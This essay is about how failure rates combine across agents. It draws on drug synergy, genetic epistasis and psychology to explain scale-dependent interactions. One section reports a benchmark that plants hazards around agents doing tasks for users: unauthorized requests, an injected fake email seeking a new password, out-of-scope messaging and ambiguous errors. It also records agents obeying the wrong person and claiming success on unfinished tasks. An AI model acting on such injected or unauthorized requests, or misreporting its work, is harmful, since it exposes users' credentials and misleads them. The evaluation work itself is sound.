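For agents, the rule for combining them determines which probabilities to multiply. Suppose two agents fail on 6% and 8% of tasks when working alone, and their failures are independent.

If any member's failure sinks the ensemble, as one bad translation spoils a safety notice, the ensemble succeeds only when both agents succeed. Success probabilities multiply:

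0.94 × 0.92 = 0.8648, so the expected failure rate is 13.52%

If every member must fail, as when two reviewers check the same change and either can block it, failure probabilities multiply:

0.06 × 0.08 = 0.0048, so the expected failure rate is 0.48%

The two results differ by a factor of 28, although both are multiplicative expectations. An ensemble that fails in 5% of runs fails far less often than independence predicts under the any-failure rule, but about ten times as often as it predicts under the all-fail rule. "More failures than the multiplicative expectation" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator states the composition rule.

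Under the any-failure rule, the expected 13.52% is very close to the sum of 14%, because two reliable agents rarely fail on the same task. The same arithmetic explains why yeast geneticists could ignore the difference between Product and Additive for mild mutations. The gap widens as the total failure rate rises. If ten independent agents each fail on 6% of tasks, the ensemble fails on 46% of tasks, whereas adding their rates gives 60%.

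The coder-reviewer table contains the same ambiguity. Multiplying failure rates gives the weak pair's actual failure rate of 24%. But the changes also lower the *success* rate from 98% to 94% and 92%, and multiplying success rates gives 0.94 × 0.92 ÷ 0.98 = 88.2%, or an expected failure rate of 11.8%. An evaluator who multiplied success rates would report almost the same excess as one who added the increases in failure rate. The composition rule determines which calculation is right, and because this pair fails only when both agents fail, the failure rates multiply.

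Reliability engineers call a system "series" if any part's failure brings it down and "parallel" if it fails only when every part fails. The names describe how failures combine, not the order of work. A coder and a reviewer work in sequence, but they form a parallel system for faulty changes, because one gets through only if the coder makes it and the reviewer misses it. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, gives the product rules for both arrangements and warns that the independence they assume is often false, because components share models, data or infrastructure.

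The benefit of backup agents depends heavily on whether their failures are independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes that repeated calls to one model fail independently if they use different random seeds, so two calls with an error rate of p would both fail at a rate of p², or 0.36% when p is 6%. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), which models when multi-agent systems help, assumes the opposite, that parallel calls to the same base model do not fail independently. If the model always failed on the same 6% of tasks, a second call would prevent no failures.

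An experiment in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows how such a prediction compares with observed failures. GPT-5-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and a small Qwen model read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard codes on them, and a majority vote decided which codes to keep. On the seven chemicals with several codes, GPT-5-mini never failed in 70 runs, Gemini failed in 7 of 69 and Qwen in 30 of 70. A vote loses a code only if two models get it wrong, and GPT-5-mini was always right, so Gemini and Qwen would have had to fail together. If their failures were independent, this would happen in 10.1% × 42.9% = 4.3% of runs, or about three, but it never did.

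The vote still failed once, because a server error removed Gemini's answer. Under the system's fallback rule, the remaining two models had to agree on a code for it to count, and Qwen left one out. For that run, one model's failure was enough to make the vote fail, instead of the usual two, and the prediction did not include this change in the composition rule. Tunctürk and colleagues recommend testing the combining rule like any other component. They estimate that a voting step that failed on 5% of requests would remove most of the vote's advantage over the middle model, however good the agents were.

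### Three expectations for drug combinations

Pharmacologists have disagreed for decades about what combined effect to expect from two drugs that don't interact. They still use at least three definitions, each suited to a different purpose.

*Bliss independence*, which Chester Bliss published in 1939, is the any-failure rule. *An Introduction to Terminology and Methodology of Chemical Synergy* describes his example, in which an organism can die from either of two poisons. If one kills 6% of insects and the other kills 8%, the expected death rate from both together is 6 + 8 − 0.48 = 13.52%. Subtracting 0.48 avoids double-counting the insects that each poison alone would have killed. This expectation suits drugs that reach the same result by separate routes.

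The *highest single agent* expectation is the effect of the better drug, here 8%. The Minimum definition for harmful mutations is the same idea. This expectation is used to decide whether a combination is worth using at all. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, point out that beating the better drug is only weak evidence of synergy, since two drugs whose effects merely add up will often beat it too. But it is a useful test for agents. Tunctürk and colleagues advise comparing a redundant system with its best member, not its average one, and in their experiment GPT-5-mini alone had no failures while the vote had one.

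*Loewe additivity* starts from doses instead of effects. Foucquier and Guedj illustrate the reason for it with a drug that has a 25% effect at a dose of 4 and a 91% effect at a dose of 8. Put two doses of 4 into separate tubes and pretend that they are different drugs. Bliss independence predicts a combined effect of about 44%, so the actual 91% looks like strong synergy between a drug and itself. Loewe additivity avoids this by requiring

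d₁/D₁ + d₂/D₂ = 1

where d₁ and d₂ are the doses in the combination, and D₁ and D₂ are the doses that would produce the same effect alone. For the two tubes, 4/8 + 4/8 = 1, so there is no interaction. This suits drugs that act in similar ways and can partly replace each other. It also needs a full dose-response curve for each drug, which can be expensive to measure.

For agents, a budget of attempts or tokens is roughly equivalent to a dose. If two copies of a model do better than one, the improvement may come from the extra attempts rather than from teamwork, so it would be fairer to compare them with a single copy given twice the budget.

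In 1992, researchers meeting in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed that nobody had a single best model and that anyone reporting synergy should name the one they used. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, think this left the practical problem unsolved. Researchers often chose a model by habit and tended to favour whichever gave the lower expectation, because that made synergy easier to find. The same combination could be synergistic under one model and antagonistic under the other. However, *The many dimensions of combination therapy* (2024) found that Bliss and Loewe generally led to similar conclusions in simulations of antibiotic treatment, with some exceptions for drugs whose effect rises steeply with dose.

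Naming a model may not be enough, either. *A Combination of Psidium guajava and Seriphium plumosum Modulates Glucose Metabolism* (2026), a study of two plant extracts, reports both Bliss and Loewe scores. It describes the Bliss model as multiplicative, but its formula for the expected effect adds the two extracts' effects and subtracts the control, which is the additive expectation. It would help if evaluators of agents printed the formula next to the model's name.

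### Why a departure from independence needs explaining

The main objection to the multiplicative view is that it assumes the parts fail independently, and this assumption can be wrong for many reasons. A coder may write changes that one reviewer finds especially hard to check. Two agents may fail on the same difficult tasks without influencing each other. The ensemble may not follow its stated composition rule, as happened when Gemini's answer went missing. The solo rates may come from easier tasks than the joint runs, or the result may be chance. A departure from the product is evidence that something in the calculation is wrong, but it doesn't identify what.

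In the hazard-code experiment, Gemini and Qwen had no joint failures, compared with three expected under independence. This may be only weak evidence that the models have usefully different weaknesses, because all of Gemini's failures were on one chemical and all of Qwen's were on three others. If one model fails on one chemical out of seven and another fails on three, picked at random, they have a 4/7 chance of not overlapping. Because the failures were concentrated in particular chemicals, the seventy runs were closer to seven observations for this purpose.

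Yeast data can mislead in similar ways. In one data set that Mani and colleagues examined, double mutants with severe defects grew better than expected under every definition. The researchers suspected that some strains had picked up further mutations that compensated for the damage. If so, the deviation would be weak evidence about the two deleted genes.

A joint failure rate equal to the product doesn't prove independence either. Two reviewers might tend to miss the same faults, which would raise the joint rate, and also correct some of each other's mistakes, which would lower it. If the two effects cancelled, the joint rate would still equal the product.

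These are reasons to interpret departures from an expectation cautiously, but evaluators still need one. An evaluator who says that a group fails "surprisingly often" is already comparing it with some expectation, and the comparison is harder to check if that expectation is unstated. The prediction of three joint failures was useful even though it was wrong, because it gave Tunctürk and colleagues a reason to look at which chemicals each model had failed on. Tang and colleagues similarly recommend using synergy scores to choose drug combinations for further study, not to prove how the drugs work.

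The choice of expectation can also be revised later. Calzone, Barillot and Zinovyev (2015), in *Predicting genetic interactions from Boolean models of biological networks*, tested four rules on simulated cells and found that the best-fitting one varied with the network, the outcome and even the starting conditions. Mani and colleagues asked geneticists to publish their growth measurements so that others could reclassify the interactions under any definition. For agents, that means publishing every solo and joint failure rate, the number of runs behind each, and the composition rule.

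## How an interaction appears on one scale and vanishes on another

Publishing every failure rate lets other evaluators recalculate an interaction under any definition, but they may then disagree about whether there is one. In the coder-reviewer example, the failure rates are 2% for the strong pair, 6% with only a weak coder, 8% with only a weak reviewer and 24% for the weak pair. The table shows what the weak pair's rate would be if the two effects added up on each of four common scales:

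| Scale on which effects add | Expected rate | Observed minus expected |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 12% | +12 points |
| Log of the failure rate | 24% | 0 |
| Log of the odds of failure | 21.4% | +2.6 points |
| Log of the success rate | 11.8% | +12.2 points |

Taking logs turns multiplication into addition, so if a weak coder triples the failure rate, it adds a fixed amount to the log of the failure rate. The second row is therefore 6 × 8 ÷ 2 = 24. The odds of failure are the number of failures per success, so the strong pair's odds are 2/98. A weak coder multiplies the odds by 3.13 when the reviewer is strong and by 3.63 when the reviewer is weak. The interaction odds ratio is 3.63 ÷ 3.13 = 1.16, where 1 would mean no interaction. Logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no outcomes, tests whether the log of this ratio differs from zero.

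Failure rates and success rates give different answers about the interaction, even though every run that isn't a failure is a success. Going from 2% to 6% failures and going from 8% to 24% both triple the failure rate, but the first removes about 4% of the successes (4 of every 98) and the second removes about 17% (16 of every 92). A weak coder's proportional effect can be constant for failures or for successes, but not for both unless one of the two weaknesses has no effect.

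When failures are rare, losing 4% of the successes is nearly the same as losing 4 percentage points, so the log-success scale almost agrees with plain addition. The log-odds of failure is the log of the failure rate minus the log of the success rate. When failures are rare, the log of the success rate barely changes, so log-odds results stay close to log-failure results. In this example, the log-failure term contributes no interaction, and the whole 1.16 comes from the log-success term.

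Grossmann (2025), in *The Problem with Interactions*, gives a similar example, with success rates of 60%, 80% and 30% in three cells. With no interaction, the fourth cell's rate would be 50% if percentage points add, 40% if success rates multiply, 53.3% if odds multiply, and 52.5% in a probit model, a relative of logistic regression based on the normal curve. More data can't resolve this disagreement, because with enough runs at least three of the four models will show a significant interaction, whatever the fourth cell's true rate.

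### Which interactions a change of scale can remove

The psychologist Geoffrey Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, asked which interactions would remain under any reasonable change of scale. He imagined a memory experiment in which people recalled less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop was larger in one condition than in the other. A researcher might conclude that people forgot faster in that condition. But the researcher wants to know how much information is left in memory, measures the probability of a correct answer instead, and usually knows only that more information means more correct answers. Loftus drew four curves that could connect the two. With two of them the interaction was also present in memory, with another it vanished, and with the last it reversed.

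All four curves preserve order, meaning they may change the gaps between values but never swap two values. An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it vanish.

The coder-reviewer interaction is removable because a change of scale can eliminate it while preserving the order of the four values. On the new scale, 2% becomes 0, 6% becomes 1 and 8% becomes 2, so a weak coder adds 1 when the reviewer is strong. To remove the interaction, a weak coder must also add 1 when the reviewer is weak, which puts the weak pair at 3. A weak reviewer then adds 2 with either coder, and the weak pair still has the highest value, so the order is unchanged.

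Those steps would give the weak pair the value 3 even if it failed in 9% or 99% of runs instead of 24%. Any three numbers in the right order would also have worked for the first three values, because the fourth is always a middle value plus a positive amount. The method therefore works whenever a weak coder raises the failure rate with either reviewer and a weak reviewer raises it with either coder, however unequal the increases.

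It stops working when an effect changes direction. Suppose the weak pair had failed in only 7% of runs. A weak coder would then raise the failure rate from 2% to 6% with a strong reviewer and lower it from 8% to 7% with a weak one. On any order-preserving scale the first change remains an increase and the second remains a decrease, so they can't be equal. This is a crossover interaction, and no change of scale removes it. The table shows how the verdict depends on the weak pair's rate when the other three stay at 2%, 6% and 8%:

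| Weak pair fails in | Effect of a weak coder (strong, weak reviewer) | Effect of a weak reviewer (strong, weak coder) | Removable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | +4, +16 | +6, +18 | yes |
| 9% | +4, +1 | +6, +3 | yes |
| 8% | +4, 0 | +6, +2 | borderline |
| 7% | +4, −1 | +6, +1 | no |
| 5% | +4, −3 | +6, −1 | no |

In the 7% row only the coder's effect reverses, but one reversal is enough to ensure that no order-preserving change of scale can remove the interaction. The two lines cross on a graph with the reviewer on the horizontal axis but not on one with the coder there, so it is worth drawing both.

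Changing the scale can also create an interaction that is absent in percentage points, or reverse the sign of one that is present. If the weak pair had failed in 16% of runs, its failure rate would be 4 points above the additive expectation but 8 points below the multiplicative one.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) added the borderline class, in which a factor has an effect at one level of the other factor and none at the other. These interactions also aren't removable, because a difference of exactly zero stays zero on every scale. But an experiment can't easily show that a difference is exactly zero, because a non-significant test doesn't prove it. If the true rate for the weak pair were 8.1%, the interaction would be removable.

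Wagenmakers and colleagues also examined how well psychologists knew about this problem. They classified all 66 significant two-by-two interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging* and found only four that no change of scale could remove. None of the articles cited Loftus. They also showed 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, graphs of invented results, each with a conclusion about the underlying mental process. Only four people identified the removable interaction as removable. None of 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks mentioned the problem.

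### One effect in every table depends on the scale

Reporting only main effects doesn't always avoid the difficulty. A two-by-two experiment yields two main effects and an interaction, and *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) shows that the smallest of the three, which may be a main effect, always depends on the scale.

Each of these effects compares two of the four rates with the other two. The coder's main effect compares 6% and 24% with 2% and 8%. Since 6 is above 2 and 24 is above 8, the first pair has the higher average on every order-preserving scale. The same is true of the reviewer's main effect, which compares 8% and 24% with 2% and 6%. The interaction compares the highest and lowest rates, 24% and 2%, with the middle two. Either pair can have the higher average, depending on how much the scale stretches the gap between the two highest rates.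 Whichever effect compares the highest and lowest rates with the middle two is also the smallest of the three.

The interaction is the smallest of the three effects under −1/+1 coding, which gives 5 for the coder, 6 for the reviewer and 3 for the interaction. Comparing the 12-point contrast with the coder's 10-point difference between averages would wrongly make the interaction look larger than the coder's effect.

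If the weak pair fails in 7% of runs, the coder has the smallest effect, with weak coders failing 1.5 percentage points more often than strong ones on average. Replacing the rates 2, 6, 7 and 8 with 0, 1, 2 and 3 keeps them in the same order but reduces that average difference to zero, while the interaction remains. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the coder's effect depends on the reviewer, but not the claim that the weaker coder is worse on average on every scale.

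In an addendum to the same article, the psychologist Geoffrey Iverson sorted the 24 possible orderings of four different averages. The interaction is removable in eight of them, the ones in which each factor always shifts the average in the same direction. Evaluators should expect this pattern when they replace strong models with weak ones.

Loftus pointed out that we can learn more from a pattern that doesn't cross over if we know which way the curve relating underlying weakness to failure rate bends, even if we don't know its exact shape. If each extra unit of weakness adds less to the failure rate than the one before, a gap that widens from 4 points at low failure rates to 16 at high ones must reflect a widening gap in weakness. If each unit adds more than the one before, the curve alone could produce the widening. Knowing only that the curve is S-shaped doesn't help, because it bends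 both ways.

The other way is to test more than two levels of each factor. Here is one of Loftus's examples, with his percentages read as the failure rates of three coders and three reviewers:

| | Coder A | Coder B | Coder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer P | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Reviewer Q | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Reviewer R | 50% | 70% | 90% |

The rankings don't cross over, since the coders get worse from A to C with every reviewer and the reviewers get worse from P to R with every coder. Even so, no change of scale can make the effects additive. Suppose one could, and let each letter stand for that agent's contribution on the new scale. R with B fails more often than Q with C (70% against 65%), so R + B > Q + C. Q with A fails more often than P with B (45% against 35%), so Q + A > P + B. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling B and Q gives R + A > P + C. But R with A fails in 50% of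 runs and P with C in 55%, which is a contradiction. Measurement theorists call this test double cancellation. An evaluator can therefore sometimes establish an interaction from nine cells that could not be detected from any four of them.

### Floors and ceilings

A failure rate can't go below 0% or above 100%, and interactions appear easily near either limit. Suppose the strong pair fails half the time on a set of hard tasks, and either weakness alone raises the failure rate to 80%. Even if the weak pair fails every time, the contrast is 100 − 80 − 80 + 50 = −10 points. A report could truthfully call this a negative interaction, and a reader could conclude that the weaknesses partly cancel out, even though the weak pair can't do any worse.

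Floors produce the opposite impression. Suppose the true failure rates in four cells are 0.05%, 0.5%, 0.5% and, for the weak pair, 5%. These rates have no interaction on the log-failure scale. If an evaluator runs 250 easy tasks per cell, the first three cells will all show no failures about 7% of the time. Each weakness would then appear harmful only in combination with the other, which would be a borderline interaction if it were real. Wagenmakers and colleagues warn against claiming a borderline interaction from a condition that was too easy or too hard, because a test has little chance of detecting small differences there.

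A floor or ceiling can make two different rates look the same, but it can't reverse their order. An observed crossover therefore can't be an artifact of a floor or ceiling, though it could still be due to chance.

### False interactions from models that do not fit

Psychologists and geneticists often fit an ordinary linear regression to outcomes that aren't on a linear scale. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) simulated this practice in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification*. They generated yes-or-no outcomes from two continuous predictors whose effects were additive on the log-odds scale, then fitted a linear model with an interaction term and counted how often that term was significant. They simulated 10,000 data sets for each condition, with sample sizes from 250 to 1,000.

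A test at the 5% level should have found an interaction in about 5% of the data sets, and it did when the outcome occurred about half the time. When the outcome occurred about 88% of the time, the false-positive rate was well above 5% at every sample size and rose with sample size. An outcome that occurs 12% of the time would give the same result with the sign reversed, because it doesn't matter which answer counts as "yes". With strong predictors, the false-positive rate was too high at all sample sizes once the outcome occurred more than about 75% of the time. Logistic regression kept the rate at 5% throughout.

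This happens because the curve that links log-odds to probability is steep in the middle and flat at both ends. Where failures are rare, a weakness that adds a fixed amount to the log-odds raises a low failure rate by fewer percentage points than a higher one. Two harmful factors will then seem to make each other worse, which is the effect that someone testing groups of agents is looking for. Robust standard errors don't help, because the error is in the estimate itself.

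Domingue and colleagues found similar problems with other outcomes. Counts, such as errors per run, produced false interactions when the predictors multiplied the expected count. Scores with a floor did so even when the floor affected relatively few observations. The standard remedies are Poisson regression for counts and the Tobit model for floors. There was no ready remedy for scores whose units represent larger differences at one end of the scale than at the other, because the analyst usually doesn't know how the scale is distorted. Many graded scores for agents probably have uneven units like these.

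A two-by-two experiment can also show an interaction on one scale and none on another. Suppose the coder and reviewer had no interaction in log-odds, so that the weak pair's true failure rate was 21.4%. The contrast would still be 21.4 − 6 − 8 + 2 = 9.4 percentage points. A test of that contrast at the 5% level would be significant in about 38% of experiments with 100 runs per cell, 75% with 250, and nearly all with 1,000.

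These results are less clearly false than those in the simulations. With continuous predictors, a linear model with an interaction term can't follow the true curve, so it gets the failure rates themselves wrong. With four cells it reproduces all four rates exactly, so the 9.4 points are real extra failures. But it would be a mistake to read them as evidence that the weak coder makes the reviewer worse at its job. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, an article on interactions in psychology, describes this sort of error as getting "the technically correct answer to the wrong question".

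Domingue and colleagues mention a study by Coleman and colleagues (2020) that tested whether genetic risk for major depression mattered more among people who had experienced trauma. The interaction was significant in a linear model but not in a logistic one. The probability of depression rose much more steeply with genetic risk among people with trauma, while the log-odds rose at the same rate in both groups.

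### Four hazards at once

A large experiment on AI agents shows how much difference the scale can make in practice. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, introduced BackDrop, a benchmark that plants everyday hazards around an agent while it works. The agent carries out tasks for a user in a simulated set of nine apps, including email, payments and shopping. In one task, for example, it has to change the user's Venmo password to one the user has picked. There are four hazards:

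- Authority: someone other than the user asks for a change to the task, such as a contact who emails to suggest a different password.
- Injection: text in a record asks for something unrelated, such as a fake Venmo email that wants the new password in reply.
- Boundary: a message asks the agent to act in an app that the task doesn't need, such as texting the password to a friend.
- Fault: an action returns an error that doesn't say whether the action went through.

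The factors in BackDrop are hazards, and each run has a single agent, so it can't show whether agents in a group make one another worse. It is useful because the arithmetic is the same and the data set is large. Lia and Dipta tested 16 models on 618 tasks, in 202,290 runs. Each task had a clean version, versions with one hazard, and a version with every hazard that fitted the task. All four hazards fitted 591 of the tasks.

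On average, the models passed 69.5% of clean tasks. The pass rate fell to 37.7% with the authority hazard, 53.6% with boundary, 56.6% with fault and 62.8% with injection. Those four drops add up to 67.3 points, but with all the hazards present the pass rate fell by only 38.2 points, to 31.3%.

Part of that shortfall was inevitable. GPT-5.6 sol passed 92.5% of clean tasks, and its four separate drops add up to 125.5 points, so at least 33 of those points could not have appeared in the combined runs. Its actual drop was 63.0 points. It is fairer to assume that each hazard independently removes a share of the passes. Authority, for example, leaves 37.7 of every 69.5 passes, and boundary leaves 53.6. Multiplying the shares for all four hazards gives an expected pass rate of 21.4%, well below the observed 31.3%. Lia and Dipta made this calculation for each model separately, and all 16 passed more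 often than it predicted.

Here are the same results as failure rates, with the two remaining scales worked out from the average rates:

| With all hazards present | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Observed | 68.7% |
| Expected if success rates multiply | 78.6% |
| Expected if odds multiply | 88% |
| Expected if percentage points add | 97.8% |
| Expected if failure rates multiply | 164% |

The shortfall therefore holds on all four scales, although its size ranges from 10 points to 96, which is an impossible value. This is much better evidence of a negative interaction than the additive comparison alone, but a different scale could still remove the interaction. In these averages, the combined hazards do more damage than any single one, so a scale that stretched the highest failure rates far enough would make the four effects add up.

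For some models, no scale could make the interaction vanish, because adding more hazards to the authority hazard seems to have helped. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 45.6% of tasks with the authority hazard alone and 56.0% with all the hazards. Claude Opus 5 went from 35.4% to 45.8%, GPT-6 astra from 66.7% to 72.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash from 24.9% to 27.5%.

The two figures cover slightly different sets of tasks, which could create a false crossover. The authority hazard fitted only 603 of the 618 tasks, so the combined figure includes 15 tasks without it, which may have been easier. In the worst case, each model passed all 15, and removing them would leave combined pass rates of 54.9% for Fable 5.1, 44.4% for Opus 5, 71.8% for GPT-6 astra and 25.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. All four are still above the rates for authority alone, so the extra tasks can't explain the difference. For Gemini, the remaining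 gap is about five tasks, with one run per task, and could easily be chance. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, it is at least 9 percentage points.

Each hazard on its own lowered the pass rates of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. If the effects were additive on any order-preserving scale, authority plus other hazards would produce lower pass rates than authority alone. The combination produced higher ones, so if the rates are accurate, at least one of the other hazards must have changed from harmful to helpful when combined with others, which is a crossover. BackDrop can't show which hazard was responsible, because it has no series of runs that adds the hazards two or three at a time.

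When Fable 5.1 read the message from someone without authority, it acted on it in 56% of runs where that message was the only hazard and in 37% of runs where the other hazards were also present. For Opus 5, the figures were 64% and 44%. Seeing several suspicious requests together may have made these models more careful about all of them. The eight models with the lowest clean pass rates acted on the message about equally often in both cases, to within 3 points. Their combined pass rates were also the closest to the multiplicative expectation, all within 5 points of it.

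Caution can't fully explain the result, since even those eight did slightly better than expected. Lia and Dipta suggest that the hazards often break the same tasks. A task that one hazard has already broken can't fail a second time. The multiplicative expectation accounts for chance overlap, but some tasks may be more vulnerable than others to every hazard, which would create extra overlap even if no hazard changed the effect of another.

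A smaller total can also hide new kinds of failure. Lia and Dipta's grader looked for seven kinds, such as obeying the wrong person or claiming success on an unfinished task. In the combined runs, 18.9% of the failures it flagged had no counterpart in any single-hazard run of the same task by the same model. Another 21.1% appeared under more than one hazard.

Lia and Dipta describe the 18.9% as an upper bound on failures due to interaction, and it may be a loose one. They compared each combined run with one run per hazard, matched by attempt number, but agents behave differently from one attempt to the next. Suppose a hazard caused a particular failure in half of all runs, with or without the other hazards. Half of those failures in the combined runs would have no counterpart in the matched run, and the method would count them as interactions even though the hazards didn't interact.

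### Choosing a scale or doing without one

One response is to let the decision determine the scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues accept this for claims about the measured outcome itself. A reviewer of their article remarked that it is useful to know that older people forget more of what they learned over a week, whatever the right scale for memory may be, and they agreed. They objected to inferring a hidden process from the measured outcome. An evaluator who is adding up the harm from bad changes cares only about the measured outcome, so percentage points are the right scale.

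Percentage points work less well when the results have to apply to other tasks. Suppose the company moves to harder tasks, on which both coders write twice as many faulty changes and both reviewers miss the same share as before. The four failure rates double to 4%, 12%, 16% and 48%, and the contrast doubles to 24 percentage points. On the log-failure scale, the interaction stays at zero. Someone predicting failure rates on new tasks would do better to use the scale on which the pattern is stable, even if the cost of the failures is still best counted in percentage points.

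Choosing a sensible outcome measure doesn't reveal the mechanism either. Garcia-Marques and colleagues imagine a study of runners who sign up for a 5-kilometre race early or late, and run it alone or with a friend. Signing up early adds two training runs a week and having a friend adds one, with no interaction. But extra training has diminishing returns, so having a friend saves late registrants five minutes and early ones only one. Minutes are a sensible measure of a race, and the interaction in minutes is real, but it doesn't mean that early registration makes friends less motivating.

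The stricter response is to claim only what holds under every order-preserving change of scale. This allows crossovers and simple statements of order, such as that the weak pair fails more often than any other pair, but very little else. Only four of the 66 interactions in *Psychology and Aging* would pass, and the coder-reviewer interaction would not, although it accounts for half of the weak pair's failures. This standard seems too strict for a company deciding which model to upgrade, but about right for a researcher who wants to say that one agent changes how another behaves.

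An evaluator can also try several plausible scales and check whether the interaction keeps the same sign, as it did in BackDrop. Garcia-Marques and colleagues recommend this but warn that the right scale may not be among those tried. The check works best if the evaluator names the scales in advance, because with four to choose from, it is easy to find one that gives the preferred answer.

The sufficient-cause bound is an exception to the rule that only crossover interactions survive a change of scale. For the coder and reviewer, the bound is 10 tasks in every 100, even though their interaction on the log-failure scale is exactly zero. The bound concerns the number of tasks that pass with one weak model and fail with two, which does not depend on the scale used to summarise the rates.

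## Estimating the scale from the data

On the third view, the evaluator can use the data to find the scale on which the effects add up, instead of guessing. Suppose she switches five features of an ensemble between two levels each, which gives 32 combinations. In percentage points, she may need a baseline, five effects and up to 26 interaction terms to describe the results. If transforming the results with one smooth curve makes nearly all of those 26 terms vanish, the curve and the five effects are a better description, because they take far fewer numbers and can predict combinations that nobody has run.

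The 26 terms can also mislead. Sailer and Harms (2017) point out in *Detecting High-Order Epistasis in Nonlinear Genotype-Phenotype Maps* that these terms make a single fact about the scale look like many facts about particular combinations.

### A hidden trait and a curve

Geneticists call this idea global epistasis. Each mutation adds a fixed amount to a hidden trait, such as how tightly a protein binds, and a curve turns the trait into the measurement:

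T = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

y = g(T)

Here x₁ is 1 if the first mutation is present and 0 if it isn't, b₁ is that mutation's effect on the hidden trait, and g is the curve. The curve must be monotone, meaning it never changes direction. A specific interaction is an extra term in the first line, such as b₁₂x₁x₂, which applies only when both mutations are present. Whatever the curve can explain is treated as an effect of the scale, and only the remainder counts as interaction.

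A small example shows how a curve produces interactions that aren't in the trait. Suppose each of three mutations adds a third of a unit to T, starting from zero, and the curve is y = 3T/(1 + 2T), which flattens as T rises:

| Mutations present | Hidden trait | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Any one | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Any two | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| All three | 1 | 1.00 |

An analyst who expects the measurements themselves to add up finds an interaction of 0.86 − 0.60 − 0.60 + 0 = −0.34 for every pair. The three single effects and three pairwise interactions then predict 0.77 for the triple mutant. The measured value is 1.00, so the analyst also needs a three-way interaction of 0.23. Sailer and Harms simulated the same kind of curve with five mutations of different sizes and found spurious interactions among up to four of them.

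In *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis*, Brookes, Otwinowski and Sinai (2023) started with a hidden trait that had a few real interactions, in sequences with eight sites. After they passed the trait through a steep exponential curve, the measurements contained a dense set of interaction terms. They chose an exponential to exaggerate the effect, and the curves in real data tend to be more S-shaped.

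### Fitting the curve

Sailer and Harms estimate the scale in five steps:

1. Average each mutation's effect over all combinations of the other mutations.
2. Add up these averages to get an additive prediction for every combination.
3. Plot the measurements against the predictions and fit a smooth curve.
4. Run the measurements backwards through the curve, which puts them on a straightened scale.
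5. Estimate the interactions on that scale.

The curve they fit is a power transform:

y = [(p + A)^λ − 1] / [λG^(λ−1)] + B

where p is the additive prediction, A and B shift the curve, and G is the geometric mean of p + A. The bend depends on λ. At 1 the line is straight, below 1 it flattens as p rises, and above 1 it steepens.

The method relies on the two sources of non-additivity looking different on the plot. A curved scale bends the whole cloud of points, while specific interactions scatter individual points around the bend. In a simulation with both, the estimated interactions matched the true ones closely with straightening (R² = 0.93) but poorly without it (R² = 0.24).

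Sailer and Harms then reanalysed seven data sets in which other researchers had reported interactions among three or more mutations. Five had curved scales. For variants of an enzyme that makes bacteria resistant to antibiotics, straightening the scale reduced two large pairwise interactions to almost nothing and reversed the sign of 6 of 27 interaction terms. But interactions among three or more mutations remained significant in all seven data sets and accounted for 2.2% to 31.0% of the variation. This surprised Sailer and Harms, who describe the work as, in a sense, an attempt to explain such interactions away.

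The original researchers ranked the enzyme variants by resistance, then assigned them fitness values drawn from an exponential distribution. The fitted curve recovered that distribution. Someone who converts graders' rankings of agents into scores could likewise estimate only the shape of their own scoring rule.

The curve can also be too flexible. A polynomial with enough terms can pass through every point, leaving no interactions at all. Sailer and Harms therefore recommend using standard tools such as the F test to choose the simplest curve that captures the pattern without fitting noise. Bloom Lab's software package *globalepistasis* offers the monotone spline that Otwinowski and colleagues used in 2018. This curve is made of short pieces joined together, and it can bend anywhere but never switches between rising and falling. *MoCHI*, a program from 2024, fits the curve and the interactions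 at the same time, which is an improvement in principle because step 1 above takes its averages before anyone knows the scale.

One can also look for specific interactions without fitting a curve. Carlson, Andrews and Simons (2025), in *Distinguishing direct interactions from global epistasis using rank statistics*, use the fact that a monotone curve can't change the order of the mutations. If there are no specific interactions, the mutations should rank the same way whatever other mutation is present. A mutation that moves many places in the ranking when a particular partner is present probably interacts with that partner. In three large protein experiments, this method found known points of contact within the protein about as accurately as more complicated methods.

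Each jump in rank is a crossover, so the method works best with hundreds of mutations, where even a moderate interaction can move a mutation past many of its neighbours. With two coders, a rank can change by only one place. Ranks also become unreliable near a floor, because after one very damaging mutation the others make little visible difference and noise determines their order.

### The dispute over simple proteins

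The strongest evidence for the third view comes from Park, Metzger and Thornton (2024), in *The simplicity of protein sequence-function relationships*. They reanalysed 20 data sets with between 32 and 160,000 possible variants each, using an S-shaped curve with only two adjustable numbers, its floor and its ceiling. They fitted each model to some of the variants and used it to predict the others. The table gives the median share of variation that the models predicted:

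| Effects in the model | Without the curve | With the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Single sites | 59% | 92% |
| Single sites and pairs | 87% | 96% |
| Single sites, pairs and triples | 95% | 98% |

The curve helped most where many variants were at the floor or ceiling. In one antibody data set, 99.9% of the variants were at the floor, and the curve raised the share explained by single sites from 1% to 97%. Park and colleagues concluded that the rules linking a protein's sequence to its function are simple.

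In *Protein sequence landscapes are not so simple*, Dupic, Phillips and Desai (2024) responded to an early version. They had produced several of the data sets and reported high-order interactions in them. They accept that a curve can simplify some landscapes but warn that it can also hide real interactions. They simulated a protein with 12 sites, four pairwise interactions and no curve built in. The results still followed a curve when plotted against an additive prediction, and fitting one would have obscured the four interactions. They also objected that some of the data sets measure binding energies, and there are already physical reasons to expect those to add.

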